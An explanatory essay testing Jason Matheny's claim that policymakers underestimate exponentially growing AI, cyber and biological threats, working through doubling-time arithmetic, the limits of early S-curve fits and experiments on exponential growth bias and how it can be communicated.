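# Why policymakers underestimate exponential growth in AI, cyber and biological threats

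## The claim and the arithmetic of doubling

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage in every equal period, so it doubles at a regular interval called its doubling time. Savings at a fixed rate of interest grow exponentially, as do bacteria with enough food and most epidemics in their first weeks. People who judge such growth by intuition usually guess too low, an error psychologists call exponential growth bias. The error matters to governments because some of the threats they plan for can double within days or months, while laws and budgets often take years.

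Jason Matheny, who heads the US research organization RAND, applied this idea to AI, computer security and biology in an interview with Jordan Schneider, host of the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk. Schneider recorded the interview in June 2023, and *RAND's Matheny on AI, X-Risk, & Bureaucracy* (Schneider and Hauser, 2023), published that December, includes this part of it.

### Matheny's argument

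Schneider, the host, raised the idea by observing that recent congressional hearings on AI had a "very linear framing," as earlier ones on social media had, and that legislators were not taking in how fast the power of these systems might grow. Matheny agreed. He said people have trouble noticing that they are on an exponential curve because it does not look like one at first, and because human brains did not evolve to grasp changes this rapid. He saw the same difficulty in policy on synthetic biology, the design and construction of new biological parts and organisms, and in the early pandemic, when people believed they had weeks to work things out but had only days. He added that AI, cyber and biology share "self-replication and potentially self-modification," which makes policymaking especially hard.

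The answer contains three premises:

- People extrapolate in straight lines, even when the thing they are watching doubles.
- AI, cyber and biological threats share self-replication (they make working copies of themselves) and possibly self-modification (they change their own design or that of their successors).
- Policymaking on these threats suffers as a result.

Matheny made this claim in a few sentences of conversation and cited no study or figures for it. The claim is still worth testing because each of its premises can be true or false independently of the others.

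In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski doubts that evolution made straight-line thinking innate. He cites research on how people place numbers along a line. Some Indigenous villagers in the Amazon space the numbers by ratio, so that 1 is as far from 2 as 4 is from 8. American children in kindergarten do much the same, but by second grade they have switched to even spacing. If schooling and daily life teach the linear habit, training might also weaken it in policymakers.

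A different weakness of the claim about policy is that Matheny himself has offered other explanations for bad decisions. Elsewhere in the same interview, he noted that prominent biologists and clinicians had warned about infectious disease for decades, and that the United States had still not made the necessary investments after more than a million of its people died in a pandemic. In a later installment, ChinaTalk's *RAND's Matheny on the Science & Art of Public Policy*, he described weak incentives for good judgment and a "tyranny of the immediate" in the White House, where the president's next meeting crowds out larger problems. Under these conditions, even officials who understand exponential growth can act late.

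In February 2023, Matheny had also told the House Intelligence Committee that synthetic biology and AI typically outpace policy and organizational reform within government. He attributed this to commercial developers outside the usual intelligence priorities, expertise in the private sector, and technologies whose harmful uses look much like their benign ones. His statement, which RAND published as *RAND President and CEO Presenting to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* (2023), makes this case without appealing to doubling or mentioning self-replication or human intuition.

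### Earlier versions of the argument

The complaint that people misjudge exponential growth is much older than the current debate on AI. Albert Bartlett, a physicist at the University of Colorado, first lectured on steady growth in September 1969. By his own count in *Exponential Recollections*, he gave the lecture 1,500 times over about 34 years, including to the Colorado Legislature in 1970. He opened by calling the inability to understand the exponential function the greatest shortcoming of the human race. He spoke about population and energy, often using local examples. When a newspaper asked the nine members of Boulder's city council what rate of population growth they would like, the highest answer was 5% per year. Bartlett wrote to that member to point out that this rate would multiply the town's population by 32 in 70 years.

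Bartlett told of a banker who asked after a lecture whether the arithmetic of doubling was the same as that of compound interest. When told it was, the banker said he had known it applied to dollars but not that it applied to people. The story suggests that someone can know how to do the calculation without recognizing when it applies, though an anecdote from a campaigning lecturer is weak evidence of how common this is.

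The emphasis on self-replication also comes from "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us," an essay that Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published in Wired in April 2000. Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics. Nuclear weapons had required the resources of a state, but he thought these technologies might need only cheap, widely available equipment, and their products might keep multiplying without further human help. The Register's reporter, in *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000), took destructive self-replication to be Joy's main concern and was cynical about a robotic world arriving within a lifetime.

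Matheny drew a similar contrast with nuclear weapons in an interview with Eaves (2017) for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He was then director of IARPA, the agency that funds research for US intelligence. He said that a nuclear weapon left in a room for a month is still one weapon, while a small stock of a biological agent can become a large arsenal. At that time he made this point only about biology. He also named bio, cyber and AI together as the technologies he worried about most, but his reasons were that their ingredients are widely available, they have both peaceful and harmful uses, and they give great power to individuals who may not be deterred by threats. By 2023 he had extended the point about self-replication to all three, but he gave no argument for doing so, although this is the part of his claim that most needs one.

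John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, two writers on technology and society, had already answered Joy in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), objecting that nothing replicates on its own. An invasive seaweed spreads across the sea floor when it finds a suitable niche without predators, and a virus spreads among people who have not yet organized against it. Societies have changed those conditions with hand washing, sanitary codes and disease tracking, and computer users can disconnect as a last resort.

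Brown and Duguid also questioned the forecasting record. The economist Thomas Malthus had reasoned from steady doubling that population would be 256 times larger by 2000, but it grew about sixfold. In 1974 nuclear experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but there were around 100. Brown and Duguid concluded that forecasters rarely predict real exponential growth and often predict exponential growth that does not occur. They illustrated the difficulty themselves by listing natural language processing, the handling of ordinary language by computers, among the advances that always seem about to arrive. In the 2023 interview, Matheny described RAND researchers relying heavily on that technology to summarize documents and review literature.

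### Doubling time and the cost of delay

Let g be the growth per period, written as a fraction, so that 7% is 0.07. A quantity that starts at N₀ reaches N₀ × (1 + g)^t after t periods. It has doubled when (1 + g)^T = 2, and taking natural logarithms of both sides gives the doubling time:

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

At 7% growth per year, the doubling time T is 10.2 years. In his lecture (*English transcript of Arithmetic, Population and Energy*), Bartlett taught the shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage, which gives 10 here. The shortcut works because ln 2 is about 0.69 and ln(1 + g) is close to g when the growth rate g is small. It is less accurate for fast growth. Something that grows by 26% per day doubles every 3.0 days, but the shortcut gives 2.7.

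With T in hand, the quantity at time t is N₀ × 2^(t/T). A delay of length d therefore multiplies the quantity by

2^(d/T)

for as long as the growth continues at the same rate. In policy the relevant d is the decision delay, meaning the time between the first usable sign of a threat and the moment a measure takes effect. Because d/T sits in the exponent, small differences in the doubling time soon become very large differences in the outcome.

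| Days elapsed | Growth factor, doubling every 3 days | Growth factor, doubling every 6 days |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 12 | 16 | 4 |
| 18 | 64 | 8 |
| 24 | 256 | 16 |
| 30 | 1,024 | 32 |

After 30 days, the faster process has doubled ten times and the slower one five times. Halving the doubling time has squared the growth factor, since 32 × 32 = 1,024.

Officials can underestimate an outbreak because of bad intuition or bad data. Suppose an outbreak of 100 cases doubles every three days. An official who sees 100 new cases in the first three days, and expects another 100 every three days after that, will predict 1,100 cases on day 30. An official who understands compounding but relies on a published doubling time of six days will predict 3,200. The actual number is 102,400. The second forecast is too low by a factor of 32 even though its arithmetic is correct, so an underestimate is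 not in itself evidence of exponential growth bias.

These figures are close to a real case. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, estimated that confirmed European cases doubled every 3 days on average before strict measures, while most early publications had given 5 to 7 days. A new measure typically took at least 9 days to affect case counts. Cases that double every 3 days grow eightfold in 9 days (2^(9/3)). If they had doubled every 6 days, they would have grown by a factor of only 2.8, and an official could much more reasonably have decided to wait.

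The formula can also be solved for time. If a health system can cope with K times the present number of cases, the time left is T × log₂(K). At a doubling time of three days, a hundredfold margin lasts about 20 days. Adding capacity helps less than one would expect. Bartlett described bacteria that double every minute and fill a bottle at noon. At five minutes to noon the bottle is 3% full. Three more bottles would quadruple the space, but the bacteria would fill them in two more minutes. In an epidemic that doubles every three days, a tenfold increase in hospital beds delays a shortage by about ten days.

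### Why early data do not show where growth will stop

Nothing doubles forever. Many processes follow logistic growth, which starts out exponential and levels off at a limit, drawing an S-shaped curve. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, give the standard equation:

dy/dt = k × y × (1 − y/L)

Here y is the quantity, k is the initial growth rate and L is the ceiling. While y is a small fraction of L, the term in brackets is close to 1, so the equation is approximately dy/dt = k × y, which is exponential growth with a doubling time of ln 2 / k. The term in brackets shrinks as y rises. Growth is fastest when y reaches half of L, the inflection point, and slows after that.

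The ceiling L affects the curve only through the fraction y/L, which is near zero early on whatever the value of L. Suppose two outbreaks both begin with 100 cases and an initial doubling time of three days, but one has a ceiling of 100,000 cases and the other a million. On day 9 the first has 794 cases and the second has 799, a gap no real surveillance system could detect. By day 45 the totals are about 97,000 and 766,000.

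Better data would not necessarily solve the problem. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of S-curves that are exactly exponential until they reach half their ceiling. Even an infinite number of perfect measurements taken before that point cannot distinguish one of these curves from another. They also simulate an epidemic in a population that mixes two groups with different levels of immunity and different incubation periods. Two quite different settings of the model produce the same case counts for 18 days and then diverge sharply. An analyst who assumes a logistic curve and fits it early will get an estimate of the ceiling, but it should not be trusted much. In *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), the confidence region for the ceiling was extremely wide when the data covered only the early and middle stages.

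The errors also tend to run in one direction. Early fits tend to place the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level, so forecasters keep predicting that growth is about to slow. Sandberg and colleagues cite a COVID-19 forecast from July 2020 that predicted a peak in late October and 14.12 million infections worldwide. The real total had passed ten times that by the following year. Oil forecasts have a more mixed record. In 1956 the geophysicist M. King Hubbert correctly predicted that American production would peak around 1970, but the global peak he predicted for between 1985 and 2000 did not occur in that period. Later forecasters have kept predicting an imminent global peak, with little success.

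An official who extends early exponential growth will eventually overshoot, and one who fits an S-curve to it will often undershoot. Knowledge from outside the growth data helps most. A disease cannot infect more people than there are, and an epidemiologist with a good estimate of how many others each patient infects can set a tighter limit. For a new technology, there may be no such estimate. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-curve to data on AI systems and projects a plateau in the near future, but early fits of this kind tend to project a near plateau whether or not one is coming.

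### Growth by copying and improvement trends

In the interview, Matheny moved within a few sentences from synthetic biology's "own version of Moore's law" to the spread of infections. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Progress in synthetic biology and the spread of infections are both exponential, but they have different causes.

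Infections grow by copying. Each infected person can infect others, so the number of new cases per day is proportional to the number of existing cases, which makes the growth exponential. This continues until too few people are left to infect or people change how they meet. Moore's law is an improvement trend, a steady percentage change in the cost or ability of a technology. Chips don't copy themselves, so engineers have to find each advance and somebody has to pay for it, and no mechanism guarantees that the percentage will stay the same next year.

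Bartlett, too, discussed very different kinds of growth together. His lecture covers both bacteria and the price of a day's skiing at Vail, which rose by about 7% per year from $5 in 1963 to $80 in 2003. American electricity use grew at roughly 7% per year for decades and then stopped doing so, in his words "for other reasons." World oil production grew at nearly the same rate for about a century, until the exporting countries raised their prices in the 1970s. By Bartlett's figures, the world had then used 300 billion barrels and had 1,700 billion left. Growth that doesn't come from copying can end well before it reaches any physical limit, because of a price or a political decision.

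The distinction affects how quickly policymakers need to act and what an intervention achieves. In 30 days, an infection that doubles every three days grows 1,024-fold, while something that doubles every two years grows by about 3%. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law would be far too late for the infection but only one doubling behind on chips. Preventing a single infection early on also prevents the infections that would have descended from it, around a thousand within a month in this example, while closing one laboratory in a competitive industry removes one contributor to the trend and the others carry on.

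The last is how the quantity on the curve relates to harm. The number of infected people is itself a measure of damage, unlike the price of DNA or the speed of a chip. Halving the price of DNA, for example, need not double the number of people who misuse it.

All three of Matheny's fields contain improvement trends. Pathogens copy themselves, and separately, the cost of making DNA is falling. Computer worms also copy themselves, though many cyberattacks involve no self-copying program, and the tools for writing malicious software are improving. In AI, the best-documented curve is an improvement trend in the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people take to do it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reproduces the curve's exponential rise from public data but criticizes the methods behind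 it. The time horizon does not measure whether AI systems also copy themselves.

Self-modification further complicates the arithmetic because it can change the growth rate. Kucharski made this point in January 2021 about Alpha, a new variant of the COVID-19 virus. A variant that is 50% deadlier multiplies deaths by 1.5 once, whereas one that is 50% more transmissible multiplies infections by 1.5 at every round of transmission, or by 7.6 after five rounds. Mutations can also slow a pathogen's spread, so self-modification does not always make matters worse. But if it repeatedly shortened the doubling time, growth would be faster than exponential. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the quantity would pass every finite level within ten of the original doubling times. Some limit would stop the growth before then, but until it did, a forecaster who had correctly measured the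 initial doubling time would still predict too little growth.

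## Experiments on how people estimate exponential growth

Since the 1970s, experimenters have tested versions of Matheny's first premise, that people extrapolate in straight lines. They have mostly found that people underestimate exponential growth. The size of the error depends heavily on the task, and many of the people who make errors are not extrapolating in straight lines.

### The 1975 experiment

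Most later work builds on *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, which the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria published in 1975. Participants saw several years of an exponentially growing index, either as numbers or as a graph, and continued it by intuition. One series began in 1970 and multiplied every year by e (about 2.72). Rounded to whole numbers, its first five values are 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. Participants predicted the value for 1979, the tenth in the series. The correct answer is e^10, or 22,026, and 90% gave less than half of that.

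For comparison, someone who simply repeated the last increase of 93 every year would arrive at 613, about 3% of the correct value.

Wagenaar and Sagaria summarized the answers in a formula with two parameters. In a series of the form y = e^(bx), every step multiplies the quantity by e^b. Participants answered as if every step multiplied it by

α × e^(βb)

The parameter β shrinks the exponent to reflect how much of the growth rate a person takes into account, with 1 meaning all of it and 0 meaning none. The parameter α scales the result up or down by the same factor at every growth rate. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar put β at about 0.20 for most people who saw numbers and 0.04 for most who saw graphs. Typical values of α were 1 or slightly higher.

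A person with an α of 1 and a β of 0.2 would multiply the last value in the series above by 1.22 each year instead of 2.72, and predict 403 for 1979. This is even lower than the straight-line answer, because the person expects the index to rise by only 33 next year after it has just risen by 93. Raising α to 1.09 lifts the prediction to about 620, almost exactly the straight-line answer. A low answer on this task therefore does not show whether the person was thinking in straight lines.

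The two parameters help explain why some people did better than others. Timmers and Wagenaar point out that, on rising series, good forecasters differed from poor ones only in α. They gave larger estimates overall but were no more sensitive to how fast a particular series was growing. Seeing a longer run of data did not improve people's forecasts. According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, people tend to misjudge the growth factor and then apply their mistaken factor quite consistently.

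### How far the 1975 figures can be trusted

The 1975 study has hundreds of citations, and the number rose steeply during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) called it "seriously flawed" and criticized researchers for repeating its errors for decades. He also used it as an example of how easily even experienced researchers underestimate exponential dynamics.

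Part of the difficulty is that five values do not determine a curve. A fourth-degree polynomial passes exactly through 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 but reaches only 4,353 in the tenth year, a fifth of the supposedly correct answer. Nobody fits such a polynomial by intuition, but people could plausibly use a simpler one. Someone who notices that the increases are growing, and extends that pattern from the last three values, gets 1,483. The psychologist Gregory Jones argued for years that people's answers follow polynomials. Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, reanalyzed another researcher's data on rising prices and concluded that a polynomial model fitted them better than Wagenaar's exponential one. If he is right, the participants noticed the acceleration but chose the wrong family of curves, which is a milder error than seeing a straight line.

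The scoring is also harsh, because five years of compounding magnify any error in the growth factor. The first step in the series, from 3 to 7, is a factor of 2.33 after rounding. Someone who compounded that factor correctly from 148 would predict about 10,200, less than half the correct value. Someone who thought the index doubled every year would predict 4,736. The 90% who "underestimated" could therefore include people who understood compounding well.

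These objections weaken the 90% figure much more than the finding that people guess low. The typical values of α and β imply an answer around 2% of the correct one, which is far too low for rounding or a slightly wrong growth factor to explain. The choice of curve is a more serious problem, because an exponential is not the only reasonable way to continue a series of five numbers. But several later experiments state the growth rate outright, and the choice of curve cannot explain errors in those.

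In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend linear and exponential trends in scatterplots. The participants' linear forecasts were precise and largely unbiased, but their forecasts for noisy exponential data were too low, so the difficulty is specific to exponential growth rather than a general weakness at extrapolation.

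### Series that fall instead of rise

Timmers and Wagenaar tested whether growth is easier to judge when it is presented as a falling series. A government, for example, can report the same population growth as people per square mile, which rises, or as square miles per person, which falls. They gave 35 students at Utrecht a set of 21 falling series, each covering 1971 to 1975. The students had 30 seconds per series and were told not to use formulas. One group predicted the value for 1980, and the other estimated when the series would reach a given value.

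The students did far better than earlier participants had done with rising series. The best quarter answered correctly, and the median β was between 0.54 and 0.65, about three times the usual figure. Suppose a quantity grows by a factor of e^0.9, or 2.46, every year. Over five years it grows 90-fold, but a person with an α of 1 and a β of 0.2 expects it to grow only 2.5-fold, an error of a factor of 37. If the same series is inverted so that it falls, a person with the median parameters for series that began near 25,000 is wrong by a factor of about 3.

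The students who had to name a date did better still. The correct answer was always 1980, and even at the third quartile, where answers were less accurate, the estimates were 1980, 1982 and 1982. An official who cannot say how many patients there will be in a month might still give a usable estimate of when the hospitals will be full.

Timmers and Wagenaar explained the improvement by task difficulty. A falling series has already covered most of the distance to its final value when participants see it, and the answer cannot fall below zero. With a rising series, the correct answer lies far outside the range of the numbers shown. They compared this to testing strength with a 1,000-kilogram weight, which cannot separate the strong from the weak because nobody can lift it. If they are right, the very low β from 1975 is little evidence of how well people perceive growth, because the task was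 too hard to measure it.

The experiment also counts against the simplest version of Matheny's premise, that people think in straight lines. A straight line drawn through a falling exponential series soon reaches zero, so people who thought this way would have overestimated the decline. Most of these students underestimated it, at least when it was steep.

The advantage of falling curves was smaller when Timmers and Wagenaar used graphs. They showed 27 students pairs of curves that would reach the edge of the page at the same point. In 67% of choices, the students expected the curve whose sharpest bend was visible to get there first. When the visible part of a curve is still nearly flat, as in the early weeks of an epidemic, people expect it to take longer than it will.

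### When people know the growth rate

Estimating a growth rate from raw numbers and compounding a known rate are separate skills, and the second is closer to what an official does with a briefing. Mother Jones (2009) reported an experiment in which two researchers asked participants how large an economy would be after growing by 5% a year for 25 years. The correct answer is 3.39 times its original size. About nine in ten participants guessed too low, and only 10 to 15% gave an answer between half and double the correct one.

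This result is surprisingly poor. Adding 5% of the original amount every year, without compounding, gives 2.25 times the original, which is between half and double the correct answer. Roughly three quarters of the participants must therefore have made larger errors than a linear estimate would have. The magazine's writer reasoned in doublings and guessed fourfold, which is only 18% too high.

The best evidence on how common the bias is comes from Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*. They put ten questions about the value of financial assets to a representative sample of Americans and paid them for accuracy. The participants answered online and could use a calculator, a spreadsheet or a friend. Levy and Tasoff then estimated for each person an accuracy, a, between full neglect of compounding and correct perception. For a constant interest rate i over T periods,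 a person with accuracy a believes that money will multiply by

(1 + a × i)^T + (1 − a) × i × T

If a is 1, the second term disappears and the formula gives ordinary compound interest. If a is 0, it reduces to 1 + i × T, a straight line. If a is between 0 and 1, the person behaves as though only part of the interest earned further interest.

About a third of the sample had an accuracy of 0, so the straight-line description fits them exactly. The median accuracy was 0.6, and 96% of participants were below 1. Three quarters gave exactly the right answer for a single period, before any interest had compounded. This conflicts with the 1975 formula, which implies an error from the first step. It also indicates that these participants' errors came from compounding, since they could work out a percentage.

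The same accuracy produces small or enormous errors depending on how many times the quantity compounds. The table applies the formula to three cases.

| Growth | True multiple | Accuracy of 0.6 (median) | Accuracy of 0 (straight line) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year for 25 years | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 7% a year for 40 years | 15.0 | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| 26% a day for 30 days (doubling every 3 days) | 1,024 | 80 | 9 |

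The median American underestimates the economy after 25 years by about a quarter, but would underestimate the epidemic after one month by a factor of 13. The last row extends a model of financial judgment to a disease, so the 80 is not a measurement. Still, the comparison shows why mistakes that are tolerable in personal finance could be disastrous in an outbreak.

The middle column also shows why errors are hard to diagnose after the fact. A person with an accuracy of 0.6 still expects exponential growth in the long run, but at only 60% of the true rate. In the epidemic, that person would believe the doubling time was 4.8 days when it was really 3, an error almost as large as the error in most early publications on COVID-19. An official's underestimate could therefore come from ordinary intuition or from bad data, so an investigator would need to know what figures the official had seen to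 tell which.

For falling quantities, the errors of Levy and Tasoff's American participants differed from those of Timmers and Wagenaar's Utrecht students. The Americans underestimated the value of a shrinking asset, as if they were subtracting the same amount every year, while the students expected steep declines to be gentler than they were. This is probably because the tasks differed. The Americans knew the percentage but failed to compound it, whereas the students had to work out the rate from the numbers and judged it too small. Both mistakes lower estimates of a rising quantity, which may be why people underestimate growth so reliably.

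Some wrong answers have causes other than exponential growth bias. On questions about regular deposits into an account, a third of the answers were smaller than the sum of the deposits. Misunderstanding compounding can't explain this, because even someone who ignored interest would reach that sum, and Levy and Tasoff concluded that some participants could not add.

### Whether the bias affects decisions

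Researchers have looked hardest at household finance for evidence that underestimating exponential growth affects people's decisions as well as their quiz answers. In *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), a majority of participants expected retirement savings to grow linearly over 40 years and so grossly underestimated the final balance. People who expect linear growth see less reason to start saving early.

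Consistent with this pattern, an accuracy of 1 rather than 0 was associated with 55 to 90% more accumulated assets among Levy and Tasoff's participants, after adjustment for income, education, age and other characteristics. They estimated that the bias costs the median American the equivalent of 2 to 5% of lifetime wealth, though they describe this as a back-of-the-envelope figure.

The economists Stango and Zinman had reached a similar result in 2009 with older data. According to Levy and Tasoff's summary, Stango and Zinman used a question about loan interest in the American Survey of Consumer Finances of 1977 and 1983. People who made larger errors on the question had more short-term debt relative to income, held a smaller share of their portfolios in stocks, saved less and had lower net worth. Their long-term debt was no different, as Stango and Zinman's model predicted. This measure was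 much cruder than Levy and Tasoff's ten paid questions, because it relied on a single question that offered no reward for a correct answer and required several steps of arithmetic and some idea of typical interest rates.

Both findings are correlations, so they don't show that getting better at compounding leads people to save more. People who understand compound interest well may also be more patient, or may have learned about it because they had savings to manage.

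A later study by Stango and Zinman is more useful for thinking about government because it concerns a remedy. The gap between the interest rates paid by the most and least biased borrowers narrowed where authorities enforced a law requiring lenders to disclose a loan's annual percentage rate. Borrowers did not need better intuition, because lenders did the calculation and showed them the result.

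### Whether people know they are wrong

*Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) tested whether people recognize that their intuition is poor and seek help. Business students answered 14 questions on household finance twice, first with only pen and paper and then with a pocket calculator. After each answer in the first round, they stated how likely it was to be within 10% of the truth and how much they would pay to have their calculator answer count instead. Students could earn up to 29 euros each for accurate answers and honest statements of confidence.

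The design separates arithmetic errors from conceptual ones. A calculator removes arithmetic problems, such as the difficulty of working out 1.05^25 in one's head. The remaining errors are conceptual, such as not knowing which formula applies. The questions ranged from the future value of a single investment, for which most of these students knew the formula, to that of a savings plan with yearly deposits, for which most did not.

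The students greatly overestimated the accuracy of their intuitive answers. They also offered too much for the calculator on average, sometimes far more than it was worth to them. Their bids depended mainly on how unsure they felt and had little to do with how much the calculator helped, so they bid for it on hard questions where their main problem was not knowing what to calculate. Cordes and colleagues also cite earlier work in which calculators made some answers worse, because people trusted a wrong formula over common sense.

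This suggests that making forecasts available on request is a weak safeguard for governments. The people most confident in their own judgment are the least likely to ask, and those who do ask may want more precise arithmetic when they need a different model.

### From participants to policymakers

Levy and Tasoff studied the general public. Timmers and Wagenaar studied students, as did Cordes and colleagues. Applying their results to ministers or generals requires assuming that these officials share the bias, rely on intuition when it matters, and face problems like those in the experiments.

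The assumption of a shared bias has the most support. Levy and Tasoff found no relation between accuracy and either age or education, so seniority and a university degree probably don't protect against the bias. Specific training may help, since Ciccione and colleagues found that people with more mathematical knowledge made smaller errors, which fits Kucharski's doubt that linear thinking is innate. Experience is less promising. According to Timmers and Wagenaar, experience mainly raised α in the 1975 study, meaning that experienced people gave larger numbers without becoming much more sensitive to the growth rate. An official who has lived through one epidemic might learn to expect big numbers but still fail to distinguish a doubling time of three days from one of six.

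It is much less clear that policymakers rely on intuition. Ministers have epidemiologists and economists to calculate for them, and most experiments forbid such help. Levy and Tasoff allowed it, and nearly all of their participants still gave estimates that were too low, but the participants had to decide for themselves that they needed a calculator. A health ministry produces forecasts whether or not the minister sees a need for them. Intuition can still affect whether the minister believes a forecast that looks absurd beside today's figures. None of these experiments measured how people respond to a correct forecast that they find hard to believe.

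Policymakers also face a different problem from the participants in these experiments. Timmers and Wagenaar told their students to assume that nothing would stop the trend, and a savings question fixes the interest rate in advance, so a low answer is wrong. A minister has to judge whether the growth will continue, and a low forecast may reflect a reasonable belief that people will change their behavior or that the technology will hit a limit. The experts who expected 4,000 American nuclear plants by 2000 would have been more accurate if they had underestimated the trend, which counts as bias in these experiments.

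Direct evidence on people in office would be worth more than any of these arguments. Bartlett's story about the Boulder council member who favored 5% growth is suggestive, but the newspaper had asked what rate the member preferred, not what that rate would lead to. Testimony about ministers, including British ministers in March 2020, consists of recollections by people with their own decisions to defend. A proper test would not be difficult to design. Fansher and Adkins studied forecasts made from real COVID-19 counts: given 7,038 confirmed cases on 18 March, how many would there be one, two and three weeks later? Officials could answer the same kind of question during an exercise, once from the raw counts and once with a modeler's projection beside them. Comparing the two answers would show how much of the bias remains when officials have expert advice.

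## Stating growth as doubling times, and drawing it on graphs

An adviser can describe the same growth as a daily percentage, a doubling time, a date or a line on a graph. These descriptions are mathematically equivalent, but people make far larger errors with some than with others.

### Four ways to word the same epidemic

Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested several wordings on 459 students at Swiss universities. They ran the experiment online on 25 and 26 March 2020, when COVID-19 had closed Switzerland's schools and non-essential shops. They excluded students of science and engineering, asked for intuitive estimates without a calculator, and paid everyone a flat 10 francs.

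In the scenario, a country has 974 cases of an infectious disease. The number grows by 26% a day, doubling every 3 days. Countermeasures such as hand washing and social distancing would slow the growth to 9% a day, a doubling time of 8 days. Participants estimated how the disease would spread with and without the measures, and how much the measures would achieve.

Schonger and Sele tested four versions of the wording. About half the participants saw growth rates and the rest saw doubling times. Within each half, some estimated how many cases there would be after 30 days and how many slower growth would avoid, while others estimated how long the country would take to reach a million cases and how much time slower growth would gain. The table shows the percentage of participants who underestimated the growth or the benefit of slowing it.

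| Question | Correct answer | Median answer with growth rates | Median answer with doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, no measures | about 1 million | 15,000 (90%) | 256,000 (67%) |
| Cases after 30 days, with measures | about 13,000 | 5,000 (65%) | 15,000 (41%) |
| Cases avoided in 30 days | about 985,000 | 8,600 (94%) | 82,000 (87%) |
| Days to a million, no measures | 30 | 30 (42%) | 30 (21%) |
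| Days to a million, with measures | 80 | 90 (54%) | 80 (28%) |
| Days gained | 50 | 60 (44%) | 50 (36%) |

Going from 974 cases to the correct answer of about a million takes ten doublings. When people were given growth rates, their median answer was 15,000, or only about four doublings. When they were given doubling times, the median was equivalent to about eight doublings, which is much better but still too low by a factor of four. Doubling times probably help because they make the calculation manageable. Few people can raise 1.26 to the thirtieth power in their head, but a patient person can double 974 ten times, once for each 3-day period in the thirty days.

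Asking about time helps even more, perhaps because miscounting the doublings changes the answer less. Going from 974 cases to a million takes about ten doublings. Cases double every three days without the measures and every eight days with them, so the country has about 30 days without the measures and 80 with them, a gain of 50 days. Someone who thinks twelve doublings are needed will answer 36 days instead of 30. In the question about cases, a miscount of two doublings changes the answer by a factor of four. This may also be why the Utrecht students who had to name a date did well.

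Part of the improvement may come from the wording of the question. Participants who estimated time read that the country might reach a million cases, while the others had to work out the scale of the epidemic. Thirty days is also a natural guess for someone who doesn't know the answer, though this cannot explain why the medians of 80 and 50 were also right. Schonger and Sele conclude that using doubling times and time gained together fully eliminates the underestimation of the benefit. This is true of the median participant, but 36% still answered too low.

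### Why the benefit of slowing growth looks small

In the scenario, the measures prevent almost 99% of the cases that would otherwise occur within 30 days. Anyone who underestimates the unchecked epidemic will therefore underestimate the benefit of slowing it. Participants' estimates of the benefit were even lower than their own forecasts implied. When growth was stated as doubling times, the median forecasts were 256,000 cases without the measures and 15,000 with them, a difference of 241,000, but the median estimate of cases avoided was 82,000.

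The difference between two medians can differ from the median of individual differences, so Schonger and Sele also compared each person's answers. Among those who estimated the benefit before making the two forecasts, 66% of the growth-rate group and 76% of the doubling-time group gave an estimate below the difference between their own forecasts.

*Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) links the extra error to the complexity of the question. Answering it takes two exponential calculations and a subtraction, and people seem not to break it down unless prompted. When participants estimated the cases avoided before making their forecasts, their estimates came to about 37% of the difference between those forecasts if growth was given as rates, and 14% if it was given as doubling times. When they made the forecasts first, the figures were 69% and 81%. These percentages overstate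 the gap somewhat, because the analysis left out anyone whose estimate of cases avoided exceeded their own forecast of total cases. It is harder to explain the large effect of question order this way.

People may also assume that a measure reduces cases in proportion to the growth rate. Cutting daily growth from 26% to 9% is a reduction of about two thirds, and two thirds of 15,000 is 10,000, close to the median answer of 8,600. But the same reasoning would give about 160,000 for the doubling-time group, twice what they answered, so it is at best part of the explanation. Schonger and Sele did not test whether people reason this way.

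The extra error did not appear in the medians for time. With growth rates, the median forecasts were 90 and 30 days, and the median gain was 60 days. With doubling times, the median forecasts were 80 and 30 days, and the median gain was 50 days.

This second error matters because governments usually choose between faster and slower growth, rather than between growth and none. A minister could accept an alarming forecast and still reject a lockdown as not worthwhile. Knowing about the bias does little to prevent it. Among participants who estimated cases, 83% of those given growth rates and 91% of those given doubling times thought that most others had guessed too low, yet most of them had guessed too low themselves.

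### Linear and logarithmic graphs

On an ordinary linear scale, equal distances up the axis represent equal increases, such as 1,000 more cases. On a logarithmic scale, they represent equal ratios, so the distance from 10 to 100 is the same as from 100 to 1,000. Exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with a slope that depends on the growth rate, and people are good at extending straight lines.

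In the scatterplot experiment by Ciccione and colleagues, people underestimated noisy exponential data less on a logarithmic scale. When the noise was removed, they followed the curve well even on a linear scale. Their errors with noisy data fitted a model in which they sometimes mistook the exponential for a quadratic, which also bends upward but grows more slowly in the long run. Dehaene (2025), one of the experimenters, recommends in *La perception des graphiques* drawing the best-fitting exponential over the data points, or using a logarithmic scale with many labels. Drawing the curve carries a risk in policy work, because an adviser who draws an exponential through early data has already made part of the forecast.

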